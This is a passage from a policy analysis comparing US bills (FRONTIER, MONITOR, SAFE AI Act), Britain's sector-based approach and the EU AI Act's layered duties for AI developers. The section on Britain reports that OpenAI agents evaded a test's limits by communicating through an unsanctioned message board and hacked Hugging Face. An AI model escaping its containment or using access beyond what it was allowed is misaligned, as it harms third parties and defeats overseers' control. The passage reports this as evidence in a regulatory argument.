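The clause's effect depends on the agency's reasons for acting. If the Food and Drug Administration rejected a diagnostic product because it missed tumours, the clause would not apply, even if the product ran on a frontier model. An agency responsible for the electricity grid might try to use its existing powers to hold back a model that seemed about to help attackers cause a blackout. If the feared damage was large enough to count as catastrophic, the agency would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce to act instead. Cases with mixed motives could be contentious, because the clause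 applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason.

Requiring a single procedure has a sensible purpose. When officials improvise restrictions, as they did in the summer of 2026, a company can face demands from several departments with no clear way to appeal. A single procedure gives it written reasons, a hearing and review by a judge. But an agency with good evidence and a faster procedure of its own would have to wait for the Commerce Department.

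The clause protects only frontier models, so it would not stop another agency from acting against a sub-frontier model. The agency would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

### Preemption in the July version

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting connected with catastrophic harm. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. The bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, so it could apply to existing laws despite the word "new". Unlike the June draft's preemption, the July bill's has no expiry date.

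The bill lists four kinds of state law that it would leave alone:

- laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers
- rules on the use or deployment of AI, including consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models
- laws that protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI
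- rules on what AI a state government buys or uses.

These exceptions divide oversight by activity. In the hospital example, a state could punish a hospital for relying on a tool that ranked heart attacks as minor, or require hospitals to have a nurse check the tool's rankings. It could not use the deployer exception to make the model's developer run tests before release. The lawsuit over ChatGPT and minors looks safe, since it rests on general consumer protection law and concerns children. A state might also recover some influence by refusing to buy models whose developers would not share test results.

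It is less clear whether the preemption applies only to frontier models. Its headings refer to "frontier AI", but the clause protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, and the areas it covers concern "an AI model" of any size. On disclosure and auditing, a state could argue that its law on smaller models falls outside the clause because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. That argument is weaker on incident reporting, where the bill refers broadly to safety or security incidents involving an AI model and does not use the term "catastrophic risk".

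The federal bill might therefore preempt a state rule requiring the makers of models below the federal threshold to report dangerous incidents, and it would put no such duty in the rule's place. This is a more serious defect than the loss of the three state laws, because the bill replaces much of what those laws do for frontier models. Congress could avoid it by limiting preemption to the companies and models that the federal law regulates.

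### The three current proposals

Trahan changed course in November. Targeted News Service reported that on the 19th she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the bill text to follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated bill sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human direction. Obernolte had not joined the revised bill by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

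Two more proposals followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three current proposals with a Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

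| Proposal | What is covered | Who is in charge | Strongest power | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluations | Private audits, with violations referred to attorneys general | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer developers | Under Secretary for AI Security; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Suspending development, release or internal use | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
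| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Advanced models, with self-improvement as an added risk | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Blocking dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusing approval for release | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including those used internally | Commerce Department, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Blocking release and limiting the growth of capabilities | Leaves stronger laws in force |

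The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before release. Like both versions of the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to carry out evaluations. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the current proposals and has no binding federal safety standards.

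Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

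Recursive self-improvement is perhaps the clearest case for a frontier body. Medicines and consumer regulators start with a product, but an AI system that trains its successor may never leave the developer's premises, so no existing regulator has an obvious reason to be there. The case is weaker for the SAFE AI Act's liability rules, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Courts already handle injury claims in every industry, and someone who has been harmed can sue without waiting for an evaluator to notice the problem.

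The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its slow start. The Secretary of Commerce would have emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because evaluators need time to recruit staff and write standards. Still, several generations of models could appear before the ordinary system was ready.

None of the current proposals would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Six months earlier, the bipartisan bargain had included a temporary ban on state rules. Critics such as Bullock then attacked the preemption provision in the June draft but praised the rest, which suggested that sponsors could gain support by dropping that provision. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, so Democratic sponsors had less need to trade away state laws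 for Republican votes. California was also preparing to go further, with proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, which a federal ceiling would have blocked.

There is also a practical argument for a floor. A federal regulator will need months or years to write rules and hire people, and if state laws lapse on the first day, nobody enforces anything in the meantime. A floor would burden companies with several sets of requirements, but the state frontier laws are similar enough that one safety framework could probably satisfy most of them.

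A floor also leaves states free to regulate models that the federal law does not cover. California and New York have not yet used their frontier laws to do this, because both laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the July bill. That freedom would be useful if a smaller model caused or nearly caused a disaster, since a state legislature could respond without waiting for Congress. Until a state acts, the developer of a mid-sized chatbot would mostly face the same general laws and sector regulators as it does now.

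### An industry body and Cantwell's framework

One alternative to Commerce Department regulation under discussion is the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July, which resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. It is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong.

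Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its private verifier, as a company does its accountants, and might look for a lenient one. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to deter this, and a verifier that failed would lose its licence. A single industry body of this kind would leave developers no alternative to turn to, but if they came to dominate it, the whole system would be compromised at once. Neither design does much for oversight of other models.

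Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for governing frontier AI on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for legislation and executive action on "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the federal government's role in testing. The principles do not create a regulator, but a law built on them would at least have to consider ordinary harms alongside catastrophic ones. The July FRONTIER Act left ordinary harms to whoever already had the power to deal with them.

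### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debates, the White House has set up its own body, the Super Intelligence Force, which it unveiled in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is also among its leaders (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents.

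The force is closer to a coordinator than to a regulator. It brings together the heads of agencies with very different powers, and it has a voluntary accord with six companies. It has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This resembles the auditing duty in the July FRONTIER Act, but it has no basis in statute.

The accord can still have considerable influence over the companies that signed it, because they want government contracts, good relations with national security officials and a say in future rules. A leading company may therefore treat the government's approval as necessary even though no law requires it. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's pre-release approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The July FRONTIER Act would have made such informal control harder, because it would have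 let developers challenge any restriction that officials imposed on catastrophic-risk grounds outside the emergency procedure.

A company outside the accord has made no commitments under it. The task force cannot fine the company for missing the December deadline or order it to hand over a model, because a presidential task force has only the powers that existing law gives the president and the agencies involved. The administration could refuse to buy the company's products or ask an agency to use any relevant authority it has. Neither step would have much effect on a small developer that sells nothing to the government, or a foreign one that publishes its model weights online.

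The Federal Trade Commission is the most useful member of the force for dealing with such companies inside the United States. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever the size of the model, so a start-up that falsely advertised an independent safety audit could face a case. The commission's own statute gives it that authority, which its chairman's seat on the force does not expand. The authority does not include a general power to demand an audit before a model's release.

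## The case for relying on existing regulators, and Britain's experience

Governments can also do without a separate regulator of models and leave AI in medicine to the medicines regulator and AI in banking to the financial regulator. No official then supervises a company simply because it trains models. Britain adopted this approach as national policy in 2023. It has since added separate arrangements for the most capable models, so its experience gives some idea of how far existing regulators can go on their own.

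### Why regulate uses

The main argument is that the harm an AI model can do depends on how it is used. A clothes shop might use a language model to answer questions about deliveries, and a hospital might use the same model to summarise patients' symptoms. If the model invents a detail, the shop may have to refund a shirt, but the hospital may give someone the wrong drug. A single standard for the model would be too strict for the shop or too lenient for the hospital. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government white paper that set out Britain's policy, drew much the same contrast between a retailer's chatbot and a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

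Existing regulators also have statutory powers, inspectors who know the businesses they visit, and court decisions interpreting their statutes, all of which a new body would take years to acquire. Discrimination law forbids lenders from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a model makes the decision.

Relying on existing regulators also avoids the need to define the frontier. They give a product built on a sub-frontier model the same scrutiny as one built on the best model available, which a body limited to the frontier cannot do.

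A new body would cost money and compete for the few people who understand these systems. It would also have to agree with other regulators on who does what. Suppose a bank's chatbot misinforms customers about their savings and leaks some of their records. The financial regulator and the data protection authority would both be involved. A regulator of models would be a third, and the three might give the bank conflicting instructions. This objection is fair, but the bank would have two regulators to deal with anyway, so they would need to coordinate even without a third.

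Britain has a further reason to concentrate on users. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. A British hospital or bank is easy to find and has a licence or a reputation to lose. A regulator can forbid it to use an unsafe product without a foreign company's cooperation. For a country that imports most of its AI, this may be the best argument for concentrating on users, though the approach does not stop a criminal who uses the same model from abroad.

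Supporters have usually attached conditions. When ministers launched the white paper in 2023, they promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", according to the government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. Lord Kamall said at a Lords hearing on large language models that the technology trade association techUK was happy with the "context-specific" approach, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science and technology committee, said in 2024 that it was "right to work through existing regulators", Computer Weekly reported. But he wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the powers to be effective. The present Labour government has kept the arrangement for most uses of AI while adding to it for frontier AI.

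The argument is weakest where a model does harm before anyone has put it into a product. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes such a case. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. No hospital, bank or shop had deployed them. Hacking is a crime, but criminal law mostly operates after the event, and no British sector regulator is obviously responsible for checking how a developer contains its tests.

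### The 2023 white paper

The UK government announced the policy in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It said different regulators would take "a tailored approach" to AI, and contrasted this with the EU's plan for a central body. This somewhat overstated the difference, since the EU's AI Act also relies on several authorities, but it shows how ministers saw the choice.

The white paper followed in March 2023. It gave existing regulators five principles to interpret in their own fields. For software that helps a bank decide whom to lend to, they might mean the following:

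- **Safety, security and robustness:** the software works reliably and resists tampering.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** applicants know that the bank uses it, and the bank can explain a refusal.
- **Fairness:** it does not discriminate unlawfully.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone at the bank answers for its decisions.
- **Contestability and redress:** a rejected applicant can challenge the result.

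Most of this was already good practice for a bank, and some of it was already law. The white paper added a request from the government for very different organisations to work from the same list. These included the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority.

Regulators had no legal duty to follow the principles, and businesses got no new duties. Ministers feared that rigid requirements would deter companies and soon go out of date. They preferred to watch how regulators applied the principles first, and expected to later introduce a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them.

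The government also complained that a "patchwork of legal regimes" was confusing businesses and costing them money. Dividing AI oversight among many regulators risked the same problem, and the white paper's answer was a set of central support functions inside government. Officials there would look for risks that fell between regulators' remits, check whether the framework was working, and help companies try out new products under supervision. Done well, this work would give companies consistent answers from different regulators, but otherwise the five principles would just be added to the existing patchwork.

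### A separate track for the frontier

Less than a month after the white paper, ministers announced the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Although they did not present it as a retreat from the sector approach, the taskforce studied the models themselves, regardless of their intended use, which no existing regulator did.

The government had set out to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, but by February 2024 it was also considering duties for developers. One part of *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the response to the white paper consultation from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), dealt with regulating the use of AI in context. Another part examined the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems.

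Meanwhile the institute depended on the access that leading developers had promised at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Within months, according to Computer Weekly, Clark's committee was worried by reports that some companies had not provided it.

The problem remained in October 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister said that officials had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). By then the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The voluntary system therefore produces real tests by a team of more than 100 technical specialists, but it needs repeated diplomacy and requires Britain to stay on good terms with Washington as well as the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor,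 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

Several proposals would put this second track into law without abandoning the first. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, favoured narrow legislation on frontier AI and clearer responsibilities for existing regulators. It said that a new regulator for safety issues specific to frontier AI "may eventually be needed", but reported disagreement about when. Safety standards were immature, and a regulator created too soon might enforce the wrong ones. One option was to give ministers interim powers and set a timetable for a later bill.

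Interim powers would close the gap quickly. They would also let a minister who was trying to attract an AI company's investment decide whether to restrict its products.

Parliament could create the regulator that Ritchie and colleagues proposed for the most advanced AI development by expanding an existing one, as New York did with its financial regulator. But an established regulator already has other duties, so a frontier team inside a communications regulator, for example, would have to compete for attention with work on broadcasting and telephone bills.

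### *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praises the AI Security Institute's work as "invaluable", but finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harm, and no thresholds for risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
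3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

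Existing regulators can partly fill some of these gaps. A medicines regulator can already demand evidence about a diagnostic product and keep it off the market. A court can award damages against a careless company. But none of them can readily examine the underlying model before release, or stop a developer from using it internally. The eighth gap is the hardest for them to fill. The committee is especially concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A regulator that waits for a harmful use will always be too late to stop the weights from being published, although a British power to stop publication would not bind a developer in China either.

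The committee observes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents or action when official and company assessments differ. Another body, or the institute under a new statute, would need the power to require them.

There are good reasons to give enforcement powers to a separate regulator. The committee wants to protect the companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent, and both could suffer if the institute's scientists started imposing fines. Scientists who had approved a model might also be slow to admit that they had missed something. But a separate regulator would depend on the institute for most of its technical judgement, and if it hired its own evaluators, the two bodies would compete for the same people.

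The report does not treat a frontier law as sufficient. It says Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new legislation would fit together. Existing regulators would presumably remain responsible for many of the known risks. The duty to prevent harm could cover more developers than a frontier body would, because the committee's summary applies it to "AI developers" without limiting it to the largest. Such a duty would matter more than most of the ten gaps for the small company in the hospital example, which trained a model that gives out pathogen instructions.

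### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While MPs were taking evidence, the government began to create some compulsory powers indirectly, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also extends to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control, including the reporting of near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment.

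According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose of the power is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in a critical UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes something much broader. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Both descriptions may be right, because the government could first use a broadly worded power for a modest purpose.

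Smith explains that the clause could bring an AI developer within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. The same could happen with a product built on an open-weight model. Coverage therefore depends on the service that uses the model, not on the model's size. A small, old model that helped to run a power station could be in scope even if a far more capable one that no essential service used was not.

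This extends the sector approach and repairs one of its main faults. If a water company's model turns out to be easy to hijack, the company cannot retrain it, but the clause would let the authorities trace the problem back to the developer, which can. The clause would do less about dangers unrelated to essential services. If nobody used the pathogen-instruction model in a hospital or power station, its developer would not be a critical supplier. The developer of the hospital tool that misjudged heart attacks would come closer to the bill's scope, but a medical error is not a security incident, so the medical regulator would still have to deal with it.

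Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had perhaps one real opportunity to examine it, a serious complaint about a power this wide. Smith also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that delaying them would harm the country. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

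Those percentages do not clearly favour leaving everything to existing regulators, because Britain had no frontier AI law during the period they cover. If regulation caused the British delays, it was mostly general regulation, such as data protection law, which supporters of the sector approach want to rely on.

### The government's position in December 2026

The bill was still before Parliament when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had just warned him in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with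 Andy Burnham*.

Burnham's main answer was a proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham suggested to the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the labs.

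At home, the government promised to pass the cyber bill and to review whether its rules should also cover government services. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. The government did not announce a separate AI bill or a new regulator.

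The government has also resisted going further. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 4 December the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, Politics Home reported in *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

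For now, existing regulators oversee products, and the institute tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers. The cyber bill may add compulsory powers over some suppliers. If no essential service uses a mid-sized general-purpose model, no particular body oversees it until someone puts it into a regulated product or breaks the law with it.

### Whether the sector approach had a fair trial

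Britain's reliance on existing regulators has drawn criticism, though this does not by itself show that the approach failed. In a Lords debate in June 2026, three years after the white paper, one speaker called for the five principles to have a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

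Defenders can reply that the government never properly built the system it had described. The February 2024 response offered regulators £10 million to develop their skills and tools. It also put off the legal duty to follow the principles, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. The central functions were slow to appear too. A House of Lords (2024) committee headed part of its report on large language models "Where are the central functions?" The committee recommended "speedier resourcing" of the central teams and stronger investigatory and sanctioning powers for some regulators, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

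The frontier taskforce, by comparison, had started with £100 million. That money had wider purposes, and regulators have budgets of their own, but a tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with a policy that supposedly relied on them. The regulators had to learn a new technology, apply five broad principles to it and coordinate with one another, mostly without new powers. Their record is weak evidence of how the same approach would perform with good funding.

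More money could pay for specialists at the medical regulator and for a central team to give the bank in the earlier example a single set of instructions. But it would not have given any sector regulator a reason to inspect OpenAI's tests before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Given Britain's experience, the case for relying on existing regulators is therefore still fairly strong for products, but weak for what developers do before there is a product.

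The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complicates even the favourable half of that judgement. It covers discrimination, privacy and other everyday harms, which existing regulators ought to be best at handling. Yet it finds problems in how developers design and test systems before use, and it also finds that the cause of a harm is difficult to identify and that the set of regulators is fragmented. Its 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. An equality regulator may need to know how a developer trained and tested a model, whether or not it is a frontier model, before it can explain why a lender's software rejects certain applicants.

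## The case for supervising models above and below the frontier

An equality regulator could investigate a lender's software more easily if the developer of the underlying model already had to keep records of how it trained and tested the model, whatever the model's size. Supporters of graded duties want the law to place some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and to increase them with risk, rather than impose none below a threshold. The European Union's AI Act includes a version of this approach, which shows how it works and where it falls short.

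### Why duties should not stop at a threshold

If every duty begins at a single threshold, developers have a reason to stay just under it. A company might end a training run slightly early, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a large one. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that distillation and compression produce smaller models that keep much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

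Graded duties give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. A developer that does so escapes only the extra duties, and the supervisor still knows that the company exists and can ask for its documents. Some incentive remains as long as the expensive duties all begin at the same threshold.

Shared defects, which Ritchie and colleagues gave as a reason to supervise developers, are a problem below the frontier too. Suppose a mid-sized model tends to miss the word "no" and treats "no history of heart disease" as a history of heart disease. A hospital, an insurer and a recruitment company could all build products on it that have the same fault. Three regulators might each find one faulty product without realising that the cause was the same. The European Commission supports rules for all general-purpose models on the related grounds that many other systems depend on them and that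 the companies building those systems need to understand the model to meet their own legal duties. Both reasons are weak for a model that hardly anyone uses, so duties should depend on how widely a model is used as well as on its abilities.

Supporters also argue that no existing regulator is responsible for developers of mid-sized general-purpose models, as Britain's experience suggests. Data protection authorities are a partial exception because training data often includes personal information. They can investigate whether a developer collected it lawfully, but not whether the model gives dangerous laboratory advice.

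### The layers of the AI Act

The lowest layer applies to general-purpose models of every capability. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page in its online edition of the Act, lists four main duties. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
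- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and other basic information do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The article does not require any developer to look for dangerous abilities or remove them.

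Those duties come with the next layer, for models with "systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. According to Maldonado, it concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed it.

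A separate set of rules covers how AI is used, whatever the size of the model. An AI system used for hiring or as a safety component in a medical device can count as "high-risk". The rules for such systems address problems such as bias, inaccuracy, unpredictable behaviour and weak defences against attack. A small, old model used to reject job applicants therefore falls under stricter rules than a much more capable one used to write poems.

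The Act also bans some practices outright. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It has no compute threshold and does not exempt open-source systems. This is sensible because cheap image models can cause this harm as easily as expensive ones.

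### Who supervises which layer

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, both the basic duties and the additional ones. It acts through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. Every reference to the AI Office legally means the Commission, under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, handle most AI systems.

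Article 75 makes an exception for a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office then supervises both. The original Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), explained that this would avoid overlapping powers. If a company's chatbot gives users dangerous advice, a single authority can also investigate both the model and the software around it without first deciding which is to blame.

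The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model. National authorities still supervise several sensitive fields, even when the same company made both the model and the system. These fields include medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

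| What needs supervision | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model of any size | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a separate company built on the same model | National authority |
| An employer that uses either hiring tool | National authority |
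| A medical device that uses AI, whoever developed the model | National authority |
| An AI feature built into a very large online platform | AI Office |

The two hiring tools could work identically and reject the same applicants, yet different authorities would supervise their makers, because the division depends on who built a tool, not on what it does. Applicants would have to rely on both authorities interpreting the rules the same way.

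Companies that build on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission's AI Office if they think the model's developer has broken its duties. In the example of the model that overlooks "no", the hospital's software supplier could complain that the developer had not disclosed a limitation. The supplier may well notice the fault before any official does.

### Designating a model below the threshold

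A model can enter the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class by crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* also covers a model that the Commission decides has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The July version of the American FRONTIER Act lacks this call-in power.

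Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission has to weigh them together rather than rely on a single figure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the thresholds could take account of how many people a model may affect. That fits the argument about shared defects, since a mediocre model with millions of users can do widespread harm.

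The procedure can both add models to the systemic-risk class and remove them. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If a model has been designated, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

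Designation matters most for a model like the small open-weight one in the hospital example, which gives out usable instructions for growing a pathogen. If the model had a free and open-source licence, its developer would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and could comply with both requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent orders that keep any general-purpose model off the market, but only with initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and here there might be none. If the Commission designated the model, the developer would lose the open-source exemption and would have to assess and reduce the danger, but many people might already have downloaded the weights by then.

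The Commission might not be able to designate this model. As Maldonado points out, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to those models. A small model that is good at virology but poor at most other things does not obviously have equivalent capabilities. The Commission could argue that the model's possible impact is equivalent, but the developer might challenge that in court. The comparison also becomes harder to meet over time, because a model can fall further behind the frontier while staying equally dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a test that would avoid the comparison by asking whether access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm.

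### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU revised the Act before much of it had taken effect. The Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, they reached provisional agreement in May 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The division of oversight between the AI Office and national authorities was contentious, and a negotiating paper published by Table.Briefings (2026) lists it among five political issues still open in April.

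The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) largely settled the matter in the AI Office's favour. It made the office's authority over systems built by the model's own developer exclusive, and extended that authority to cases where the system and the model come from separate companies in the same corporate group. Without that extension, a developer could have changed supervisors by selling its chatbot through a subsidiary. The AI Office can also inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not comply. A national authority that suspects a violation within the office's remit can ask it to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

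The amendments weakened the rules on how AI is used, at least for now. High-risk rules for fields such as hiring will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market doesn't have to meet the rules unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without complying. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

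Under Europe's graded duties, the model rules are enforceable now, but the high-risk rules that would protect a job applicant or a patient are not. Discrimination, data protection and medical device law still apply in the meantime. The European approach is therefore not yet a fair test of whether all the layers work together.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 developers received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies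 that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published training summaries.

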